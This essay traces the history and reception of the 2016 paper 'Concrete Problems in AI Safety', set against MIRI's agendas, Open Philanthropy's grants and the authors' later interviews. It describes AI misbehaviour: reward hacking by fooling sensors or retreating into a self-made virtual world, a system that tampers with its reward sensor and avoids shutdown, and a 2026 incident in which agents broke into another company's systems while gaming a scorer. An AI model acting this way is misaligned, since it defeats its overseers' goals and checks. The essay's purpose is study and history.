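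The new title is harder to date. In July, MIRI reported that it had renamed its 2014 agenda from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests". MIRI said the new title was meant to show more clearly how the old agenda resembled the new one and how it differed. That purpose is enough to explain the change and has nothing to do with "Concrete Problems". Someone at MIRI may also have thought that the word "superintelligence" put off machine learning researchers, but that idea could have come from Ng rather than from the paper.

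The two groups had been talking before either published. In May MIRI credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas for its eight problems, and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for "valuable discussion". Four of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems" therefore had some part in MIRI's agenda, and the paper in turn thanked Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning team.

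### The table of correspondences

MIRI's July post includes a chart that matches the topics of the three agendas. Rearranged into columns, and without some subtopics, it looks like this:

| MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI's machine learning agenda | "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticity | Impact measures | Negative side effects |
| — | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Distributional shift |
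| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking |
| — | Robust human imitation | — |
| — | Conservative concepts | — |
| — | Mild optimization | — |
| — | Averting instrumental incentives | — |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | — | — |
| — | — | Safe exploration |

MIRI used an equals sign where two agendas had different names for the same concept, and a wavy line for similarities that were "sometimes very rough". It used equals signs only between its own two agendas, and wavy lines for every link to "Concrete Problems".

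*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the July post, explains how close the matches are. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world, which Amodei and colleagues also proposed for the robot and the vase. Taylor and colleagues use the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials.

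Both papers discuss comparing what happens when the system acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues explain that this comparison is necessary because a robot penalized for every difference from a room's starting state would also try to stop other people from changing anything. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

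Taylor and colleagues discuss how a penalty on side effects can also discourage the effects a task is meant to have. The difficulty hardly arises for a robot that moves a box, but it is worse for larger tasks, such as curing cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is one point for every new house and one for every person whose living situation changes. Building a house for a family of four incurs five points. Building it and locking the family out incurs only one, so locking them out scores better, although the purpose was to house them. Taylor and colleagues suggest sparing effects that follow from achieving the goal and penalising the rest. This isn't quite right either, since it would also spare the later collapse of a badly designed house.

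Scalable oversight, as "Concrete Problems" describes it, deals with cases where nobody has time to inspect the robot's work closely. Informed oversight, which Taylor and colleagues describe, deals with cases where the person has time but still can't tell whether the work is good. For example, a program trained to write novels might copy one and reword it slightly. Even a program much less intelligent than its human judge could get away with this, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book was copied. Taylor and colleagues suggest training the program to submit a report with each novel, listing the works it drew on, but they don't know what form a report should take if it has to reveal kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of.

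The third pair is about unfamiliar situations. Taylor and colleagues retell what they call a classic parable, in which the US army trains a program to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The program does very well, but researchers then notice that it has learned to recognise the weather, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues want a program that can detect that its training photos showed no American tanks in sunshine, and ask a person about them.

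One existing method, "knows what it knows" learning, does this in simple cases. The program keeps every hypothesis that has fitted the examples so far, such as "the label depends on the type of tank" and "the label depends on the brightness". It answers only when they all give the same answer. For an American tank in sunshine, the first hypothesis gives "American" and the second "Soviet", so the program asks a person, whose answer eliminates one of the hypotheses. Under certain conditions, this guarantees that the program makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. But efficient versions exist only for simple families of hypotheses, and the method works only if one of the hypotheses is right.

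Taylor and colleagues say the underlying technical challenge is the same as in "Concrete Problems", but they set a higher standard for success. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recogniser whose confidence matches its accuracy even on noisy or accented speech, which they said would be a valuable achievement. Such a recogniser would still be wrong one time in twenty when it is 95 per cent confident. That isn't good enough for MIRI's purposes, because a single error by a very capable system could be disastrous.

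### The sandwich and the camera

Reward hacking is paired with "generalizable environmental goals", meaning a system's goals about the world rather than about its sensor readings. The example in Taylor and colleagues resembles the robot that covers its camera. A system learns to put a sandwich in a room from the signals of a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. It could produce the same signals without a sandwich by putting a printed picture of one in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person into pressing the button.

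Better sensors would be harder to fool, but a more capable system might fool those too. Taylor and colleagues sketch another approach, in which the designers first identify a state where there is certainly a sandwich, for example because the system watched a person put it there. The system then scores any other state by how closely it resembles this one. Resemblance depends on what the system would observe later if it took various actions, not just on what it observes now. A picture of a sandwich would no longer score like a real one, because moving the camera would show that it is paper.

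But the system could also unplug its sensors and connect itself to a virtual world of its own making, where it would observe exactly what a real sandwich would produce. To catch this, Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring that the features used for the comparison change only slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still back out and discover that there is no sandwich, so that moment does not resemble the sandwich state. If the features change slowly, the virtual world must be close to the moment before it, and therefore far from the sandwich state. They present this as an idea worth exploring and say that nobody has formalised it yet.

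They add that the whole reward hacking problem can be seen as a failure to specify suitable goals of this kind. MIRI's chart also links these goals to "realistic world-models", a topic from the agenda that originally had "superintelligence" in its title. So MIRI saw a link, though a rough one, between a cleaning robot with a covered camera and its own most theoretical work.

### What had no counterpart

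Safe exploration is the only one of the five problems with no counterpart in MIRI's own research. Taylor used it to describe the whole "Concrete Problems" agenda in an August 2016 talk, which MIRI later published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She said that how an agent can behave safely while it is still learning comes up all the time in current systems and is relatively easy to study, but probably applies to more capable systems as well. MIRI may have left the problem to others because it was already being studied. Amodei and colleagues had found plenty of earlier work on it, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that they preferred to spend their time on directions that few people had explored.

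Half of MIRI's eight topics have no counterpart in "Concrete Problems". One is robust human imitation, which means training a system to do what a trusted person would do after some thought. Another is conservative concepts, which would lead a system asked to make screwdrivers to make fairly ordinary ones, even if extremely tiny ones were cheaper. A third is averting instrumental incentives, which means designing systems that have no reason to deceive their operators or compete with people for resources, whatever their main goal is.

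The fourth, mild optimization, comes most directly from Bostrom. Taylor and colleagues describe a machine told to make only 1,000 paper clips, which uses everything at its disposal to be certain that it has made 1,000. Bostrom had suggested designing machines to settle for a plan that is good enough, but he acknowledged a flaw. If a machine is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and accepts any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it could accept the first plan it finds, which could be to make as many as it physically can. Taylor had proposed that the machine choose at random from the best 1 per cent of its possible actions. This requires a pool of actions where a random choice is safe but one from the top 1 per cent is likely to do the job, and such a pool is difficult to define.

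Taylor and colleagues write that many present systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources and abilities to be anything else. If so, researchers in 2016 had little to experiment on, which would explain why mild optimization isn't in a paper about problems that are ready for experiment. This doesn't explain every gap in the table. Image classifiers already make the kind of edge-case errors that conservative concepts are supposed to prevent, such as mistaking a slightly altered panda for a gibbon. Amodei and colleagues also discuss shutdown briefly, under side effects, although MIRI showed no link between their list and its own work on instrumental incentives.

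The remaining topics appear only in the 2014 agenda. Logical uncertainty, for example, is about how to reason well about a mathematical statement without the time or computing power to prove it. Vingean reflection is about how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself. Neither has an obvious connection to the office-cleaning robot that "Concrete Problems" uses as an example.

### Approval with reservations

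Taylor and colleagues call "Concrete Problems" valuable and "appropriately, more concrete" than either of MIRI's agendas. Yudkowsky is the second author of Taylor's paper, but he may not have chosen those words himself, and he could consider the agenda valuable but still far from sufficient.

Taylor and colleagues disagreed with "Concrete Problems" about method. They wanted solutions that would still work for much more capable systems, and considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. The trip wire in "Concrete Problems" depends on this, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged. The same objection applies to experiments in general. An experiment with a weak agent can show that a kind of failure exists, but good behavior doesn't show that a remedy works, because the agent may just be too weak to get around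 it.

In the July post, MIRI argued that a basic formal theory of reasoning and decision-making could provide very strong guarantees about advanced AI, and that alignment would be much harder without one. Amodei and colleagues could have answered that nobody knew whether such a theory would apply to the systems people were building, while machine learning researchers could begin the programme in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at once.

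In her talk, Taylor acknowledged that MIRI's machine learning agenda rested on three assumptions: that future AI would resemble present machine learning, that AI with general abilities would arrive fairly soon, perhaps in the next couple of decades, and that building such an AI to carry out limited tasks was a good idea. She was not confident that all three were true. "Concrete Problems" does not depend on a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive, which made it easier for a sceptic like Ng to accept.

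Taylor thought it was useful to have several agendas because researchers with different points of view would be less likely to miss something important, and could be more confident when "relatively independent approaches" reached similar conclusions. The second reason is weak for MIRI and "Concrete Problems" because several of the same people had discussed both lists, so the overlap between them is poor evidence that either is right.

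In a strategy post on 5 August, MIRI (2016) counted the paper among several signs that alignment research was going "(relatively) mainstream". Another was that Schmidt and the press had reacted well to the "kill switch" paper. MIRI said it wanted the problem solved, whether or not by MIRI, and was excited by the new attention. But it said its own approach remained unusual because it concentrated on the parts of the problem that were furthest off and least understood, and that universities and companies had the least incentive to study. MIRI argued that without its work, this part of the conversation would be almost entirely neglected.

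MIRI had a practical reason to say this. It was planning a large fundraiser for September, and donors might well ask why it needed their money now that Google was interested. Even so, the argument is fairly plausible, because the six authors had no plans to study Vingean reflection and few companies would have paid anyone to do so.

### Open Philanthropy's recommendation

Holden Karnofsky recommended the paper on Open Philanthropy's blog on 22 June, in a four-sentence post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). He thought it would be useful to anyone who wanted a sense of "the tractability of reducing potential risks from advanced AI", and as a guide to the kinds of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund in this area.

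Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether there is useful work to do). In May 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, but that tractability had been his biggest reservation. Like Ng, he had thought that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile.

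By May he had changed his mind, for two reasons. He now saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. After more conversations about open technical problems, he also thought there was a lot of work worth doing whenever it arrived. A note dated 24 June refers readers to "Concrete Problems" in its section on tractability for more on the technical challenges. He was already persuaded that the work was possible, and the paper gave him something to show people who doubted it.

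The paper also helped with Karnofsky's other concerns about as much as he could have hoped, because Google Brain researchers led it and its main example was an office robot. In May he had complained that few people at the organisations devoted to AI risk had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and he wanted top researchers in the field to lead the work on safety. He also worried that crude media accounts of the danger could bring premature regulation, and that this prospect would turn researchers against the whole subject.

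Karnofsky's post disclosed, without naming them, that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. GiveWell had named Amodei and Steinhardt as scientific advisers in its 2015 overview of the subject, and had listed research areas that they recommended. These included making machine learning systems better at detecting when they are likely to be wrong and more robust when their surroundings change, which together come close to the problem of distributional shift. The people Amodei and colleagues thanked for comments included Karnofsky, as well as Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who investigated grants for Open Philanthropy.

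Karnofsky was recommending work by his own advisers on subjects some of them had suggested to him a year earlier. He had also discussed the paper with them before it came out. He disclosed the main connection, and he may have been right about the paper, but his enthusiasm was not an independent judgment. In May he had acknowledged this sort of risk, writing that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" with its closest technical advisers.

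As one precaution, Karnofsky talked to researchers he didn't know well, especially sceptics. By the time of the May post, Open Philanthropy had asked 35 researchers and spoken to 25, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and those with views seemed generally supportive. These conversations are some evidence of what machine learning researchers thought just before the paper appeared, but a few prominent people he suspected of being very sceptical had declined to talk, and others may have been polite to a possible funder.

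### "Accident risk" before the paper

Open Philanthropy's writers had already used the word "accident" for Bostrom's scenario. In the 2015 overview, GiveWell described *Superintelligence* as a book about "a particular kind of accident risk".

Karnofsky developed the idea in May 2016. He divided the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and other risks such as unemployment. Accidents could come from a mismatch between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify, from a system's failure to notice that its circumstances have changed, or from other technical problems. The first two resemble the wrong objective functions and distributional shift described in "Concrete Problems". His main example was a system that alters its own reward sensor to report the highest possible reward, then avoids being shut down for as long as it can. He pointed out that it might behave well in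 testing and start doing this only once it was more sophisticated and had more experience of the world.

Karnofsky was writing about accidents that could be global catastrophes. He thought them unlikely overall, though possibly likely enough to matter a great deal, and said the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the time. Amodei and colleagues also called a broken vase an accident. The two uses are compatible but bring different things to mind. A reader of Open Philanthropy's posts that spring would naturally have connected "accident risk" with Bostrom, while an engineer like Pendleton, who had presumably not read them, thought of cars and drones.

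Open Philanthropy kept using the word "accident" for some time. Its page on the cause lists "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects", any of which might become a global catastrophe, and describes funding technical research to reduce the risk of accidents. But in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the cause, distinguished "misalignment risks", which depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which depend on how powerful people and institutions react to advanced AI. "Misalignment" is less likely than "accident" to suggest something like a car crash, but one talk can't show that Open Philanthropy had changed its vocabulary for that reason.

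### Where the money went

Karnofsky had said that the paper showed what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, and some of Open Philanthropy's later grants were for similar work. In October 2017 it recommended $1,450,016 for a four-year project at Berkeley, according to its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. Levine and Dragan's proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, starts from the danger that "careless objective design" will produce a system that abuses or misinterprets its role. This is the problem of the wrong objective function, and the proposal's title suggests an empirical approach like that of Amodei and colleagues.

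Open Philanthropy also made broader grants. In May 2017 it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang and three graduate students at Stanford to work on AI safety and alignment. It wanted to make technical progress, train younger researchers and establish the field. In 2016 it had supported a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists value alignment among the possible topics, for instance through systems that infer what people want from how they behave.

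Open Philanthropy had been interested in such research since at least 2015, when it contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). That programme also supported Christiano while he worked on "Concrete Problems". The funding and the paper came from the same circle of people, so their similar subjects don't show that the paper led to these grants.

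Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI between 2016 and 2017. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda, and chose not to give more because it was unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The same document announced $3,750,000 for MIRI over three years in October 2017, the month of the grant to Levine and Dragan. The increase is some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not read the paper as a rebuke to MIRI's kind of research.

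That is $1.25 million a year, more than three times the yearly amount of either the Liang grant or the Levine and Dragan grant. The comparison is limited, because these are only a few of Open Philanthropy's grants and MIRI had a whole organisation's salaries to pay. Even so, a year after recommending "Concrete Problems", Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI considerably more than before.

### The LessWrong thread

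Many people on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, worried about superintelligence, but the site's link post, *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety*, drew only a handful of comments. One commenter was glad that the robot's failures were unlike those in a Terminator film, and someone replied "Yep!" Nobody in the thread objected to Olah's sentence about speculation.

The commenters then discussed whether people could keep a superintelligence locked inside a computer, which isn't one of the five problems. One cited an argument that strict containment is impossible in theory, and wondered about fooling the machine by poisoning the databases it relied on. Another thought containment was perfectly feasible as long as nothing could send information out, using a Faraday cage if necessary.

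## What the authors said they had meant

Ten weeks after "Concrete Problems" came out, Amodei told Baum what he had hoped it would do. They were speaking on Conn's podcast, in an episode the Future of Life Institute published on 31 August 2016. Amodei said the six authors had shared a general perspective, but he was the only one of them there to describe it.

### Between two kinds of writing

Amodei had begun by reading what machine learning researchers had written about how their systems could go wrong. He found a fair amount, but papers on one problem had little to do with papers on another, and many dealt with a single application. Much of the work was also older than the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted one document that reviewed it all and set out what researchers should do next.

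He had also been reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and found them "quite thought provoking". But he thought researchers studying how learning systems fail should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people were building. This, he thought, would leave them better prepared for the stranger scenarios if those came up later. He saw "a middle space" between the technical papers and the writing about the far future, where people could think concretely about present systems and draw general lessons.

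"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed the futurists near the end, in a survey of other groups. In the interview, Amodei presented them as one of his two starting points. He had some reason to emphasize them, since the podcast was run by an institute that cared about the long term, but the paper drew on Armstrong's work and Christiano's essays, which suggests that he wasn't inventing the connection.

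Baum also asked whether it would really be hard to teach a machine what to throw away. Amodei was optimistic about that case, but called the robot "a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be. A concert ticket, for example, is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. Many reporters had treated the parable as a list of household hazards.

### The same failures in a more powerful system

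Amodei told Baum that many of the long-term risks were instances of the problems in the paper, especially side effects and reward hacking. As he understood Bostrom, they were both talking about the same kind of failure. If those problems occurred in a system more powerful than humans, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios" in Bostrom's work.

This is right only if the fault is the same however powerful the system is, and the harm grows with the system's power. Amodei said more about both points a year later in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He said that in the paper he had tried to think about what can go wrong in principle, regardless of how powerful a system is. A wrong objective function can make either a house-cleaning robot or an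 artificial general intelligence (AGI) do something unpredictable.

He illustrated distributional shift with three cases, each involving a more advanced system. The first was the failure of Google's photo software, which had learned mostly from pictures of white people. In the second, an AGI trained in a simulation might accidentally break things in the real world. The third, which he didn't offer very seriously, was a superintelligence building its first Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy. In all three, the system faces conditions it has not learned to handle.

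On the growth of harm, he compared AGI with self-driving cars. He said that people had had cars that were 99.9 per cent safe for almost a decade, but needed 99.999 per cent. If those figures are the share of trips without a failure, the cars failed once in a thousand trips and needed to fail only once in a hundred thousand. An AGI would face a far wider range of situations than a car, and if it were running something like the stock market, one failure could do a lot of damage before anyone could undo it.

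He did not claim that the list was complete. He told Wiblin that powerful systems would almost certainly have some failures that weaker ones would not, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. He preferred to start with the problems people could already see.

The argument is also about failures, so it doesn't follow that the remedies carry over. MIRI had objected in 2016 that a fix that works for a weak agent may not work for a stronger one. Amodei answered that researchers should update their techniques as systems improve. That seems reasonable if systems improve gradually, because researchers can practise on each generation. It works much less well if a machine goes from mediocre to superhuman in one jump, and Amodei said that nobody knew whether this would happen.

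In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, reported a related worry that Amodei had described to him that July. Amodei divided intelligence into predicting what will happen, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. He said researchers had worked mostly on the first two, because in a game like Go the goal is easy to write down. He worried that if AGI came soon, people might have had too little practice at specifying complicated goals to get them right.

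An incident in July 2026 supports Amodei's continuity argument, that the same kind of failure gets more dangerous as systems improve. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating. This looks a lot like reward hacking, and because the agents were so much more capable than a cleaning robot, the harm reached another company. But wrong beliefs also played a part, since the agents already had a way to produce the right answers and mistakenly thought the scorer would check how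 they had got them. The evidence also has limits. METR relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records and says these tools are often unreliable, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models were running under reduced safeguards. The incident doesn't show whether a system more powerful than humans would behave this way in ordinary use, or whether people could stop it. It also involved hundreds of agents working together, and the 2016 paper, which was about one robot in an office, did little to prepare readers for that.

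### How tactical the disagreement was

In the 2016 interview, Amodei said that he definitely had a disagreement with the AI safety community, but he called it "more tactical". He thought the extreme scenarios might come eventually and was glad that someone was thinking about them, but he wanted to work on problems he could test. A researcher guesses that a system has some fault, runs the experiment, finds that it has one part of the problem and not another, and tries again. He said science had benefited greatly from this loop, and he wanted safety research to have it too.

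By 2017 Amodei had trained an agent on a video game in which a boat is supposed to race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the way, and one small lagoon was so full of them that the best way to score was to circle there and never finish the race. Anyone reading the scoring rule could have thought it sensible. Amodei concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, which people can't easily foresee by looking at the reward. That is a reason to run experiments, and also to worry about systems too dangerous to experiment on.

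He also told Wiblin about an attempted remedy, from a paper he had just published with Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their agent begins by acting at random. Every so often it shows a person two short clips of its behaviour, and the person picks the better one. A neural network uses these choices to estimate what the person wants, and the agent tries to score well on that estimate, which improves as the person compares more clips. The agent resembles the robot that asks its owner a couple of questions and predicts the rest of the answers.

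Amodei was blunter about the safety community in this interview than he had been with Baum. He said that before writing "Concrete Problems" he "wasn't particularly happy" with how people in that community put things. In his view, they discussed AGI in abstract terms such as utility functions (formulas for what an agent wants) and left many assumptions unstated, and what they described didn't seem actionable. The word "concrete" in the title was therefore partly a criticism of them.

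Amodei was also unhappy with machine learning researchers. He thought many of them mistook AI safety for a concern about machines malevolently rising up against their creators. Others knew better but worried that talking about safety would feed that fear. Amodei wanted to show them research that avoided the fear and still "ultimately points towards AGI". Researchers couldn't study AGI directly because nobody could build one, so they needed a "short term bridge", a problem of the same kind in a system they could test. He also thought it unwise to make "every other word" AGI. This would explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says so little about superintelligence, although he was describing a general philosophy, not the drafting of particular sentences.

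In the 2017 interview, he also disagreed with some of the long-term community about more than tactics. He said that people at places like MIRI thought the destruction of humanity was the default outcome, or that avoiding it would require solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem, and he rejected both views. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. But he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful and badly handled AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and he thought even a small chance of this deserved serious attention. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

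The choice of method probably depended on the forecast here, as it usually does. Experiments with boats look like a distraction to someone who thinks disaster is the default and only a mathematical breakthrough can prevent it, but they look like the obvious way to begin to someone who thinks safety will probably turn out to be a neglected part of machine learning. Amodei had mentioned only the difference of method to Baum, though he may have thought the same about the odds in 2016 and not brought it up.

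Amodei told Wiblin that if later systems turned out so different that the experiments had no bearing on them, he would simply have done some machine learning research, and he'd be happy with that. Kaufman asked him why, if the work was useful anyway, companies wouldn't do it without any prompting from altruists. Amodei replied that research on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to do too little of it.

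### His account of the reception

Amodei told Baum that the reaction to the paper had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He was assessing his own work, on the podcast of an institute that had funded one of his co-authors.

He was most wrong about the journalists. He remembered headlines about Google getting practical or responsible, but none of the surviving headlines describes Google that way. He was right that the coverage was mostly friendly to Google. He also thought reporters had understood the paper well and avoided mentioning killer robots, but several brought up a machine takeover, and most left out the link Amodei himself drew between the robot and more powerful systems.

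Amodei's main evidence about AI researchers was Etzioni's praise. When Baum asked whether anyone had pushed back, Amodei said he couldn't remember anyone telling him that people shouldn't work on safety. But researchers who think a paper is pointless don't often say so to its author. Baum suggested that the bigger obstacle might be people who ignored the subject. He said that when he was an engineer, colleagues would listen to his points about social impacts and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei had met this attitude too but didn't much mind it, because researchers specialise. He only wanted enough people in the field to work on safety. He said the number had been too low a year earlier but was now rising.

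His description of OpenAI in 2017 makes "extremely positive" look like an exaggeration. He told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. "Concrete Problems" and the paper about comparing clips had not convinced all of them. Some said they finally saw what safety research could be, while others said that this was machine learning and they didn't see what it had to do with AGI. Unlike most sceptics outside the company, who had doubted that AGI was worth worrying about, these colleagues took AGI seriously.

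The evidence best supports Amodei's account of people who worried about long-term risk, whose reaction he described more modestly as "pretty positive". MIRI and Karnofsky had both praised the paper, as had Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called it inspiring and "a milestone", and said that its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. These readers all had some connection to the authors' circle, so their approval isn't very surprising. But Krakovna's post is dated 22 June, more than two months before the podcast appeared, so she saw the connection Amodei had in mind without hearing him explain it there.

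### Twenty conversations at Google Brain

The best account of how the paper won support inside Google comes from memories shared years later. After leaving OpenAI, Amodei, Olah and several colleagues founded the AI company Anthropic, which published a conversation among its founders called *Building Anthropic*. The conversation covers events as recent as 2023. In it, one founder remembered "Concrete Problems" as the first mainstream paper on AI safety and asked how it had come about.

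Amodei said the paper began when he was procrastinating on another project, which he had since forgotten, and he and Olah decided to write down some open problems. People usually talked about AI safety in an abstruse way, he said, and he and Olah wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the time, which he called "almost a strange idea".

Olah remembered a more deliberate effort. (The transcripts don't name him, but Amodei had just said that Olah knew the story, and the next speaker describes his own part in it at Brain.) He called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said many people did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He recalled spending a long time talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for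 publishing it.

If he remembers this correctly, the list of four institutions served a purpose that had little to do with the paper's technical problems. His account may also help explain the sentence in Olah's 2016 blog post that dismissed most earlier discussion as speculative, which would have reassured a colleague who thought AI safety was silly. But Olah didn't mention the sentence in the later conversation, and he may simply have believed it in 2016, as Amodei seems to have believed something similar.

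The paper's wording may also be a poor guide to the authors' views, because people who need the goodwill of twenty colleagues have a reason to leave out claims that some of those colleagues would dispute. The authors may have left out the odds of a dangerous superintelligence because they were uncertain, because they were being tactful, or simply because the experiments didn't depend on those odds.

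Another founder, who had come from physics, explained why tact might have been necessary. AI researchers seemed to him scarred by the "AI winter", when funding and confidence collapsed after grand promises. They had learned to distrust ambitious ideas, but worrying about safety required believing that AI might become powerful. Amodei agreed, and said that there were some things you couldn't say in 2014. Olah distinguished caution about doing harm from caution about believing that an idea might succeed. In his example, from 1939, Enrico Fermi resisted talk of a nuclear bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they were worried about the risks.

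These recollections come from people who later founded a company on the belief that AI would be very powerful and needed safety research, so it suits them to remember a timid field that they helped to persuade. The paper was already part of the company's story by March 2022, when the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* listed it among the safety research that Anthropic's staff had done together at earlier jobs. Only two of the paper's six authors were among the founders. A third founder, a former journalist, said in the later conversation that he had written a story about the paper. He had worked for Bloomberg, so this was probably the Bloomberg coverage that MIRI listed in July 2016.

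Olah was less flattering about the list itself, saying that it hadn't held up that well and that these were "not really the right problems", though he still thought the paper important as an exercise in building consensus. He had a reputation as a founder to protect and no need to admit this, which makes it easier to believe. But in August 2016 Amodei had told Baum that he and his colleagues were going to write papers about these problems in real systems, and within a year he and Christiano had published one. So at least one of the lead authors had meant the list as a plan of work as well as a way to persuade people.
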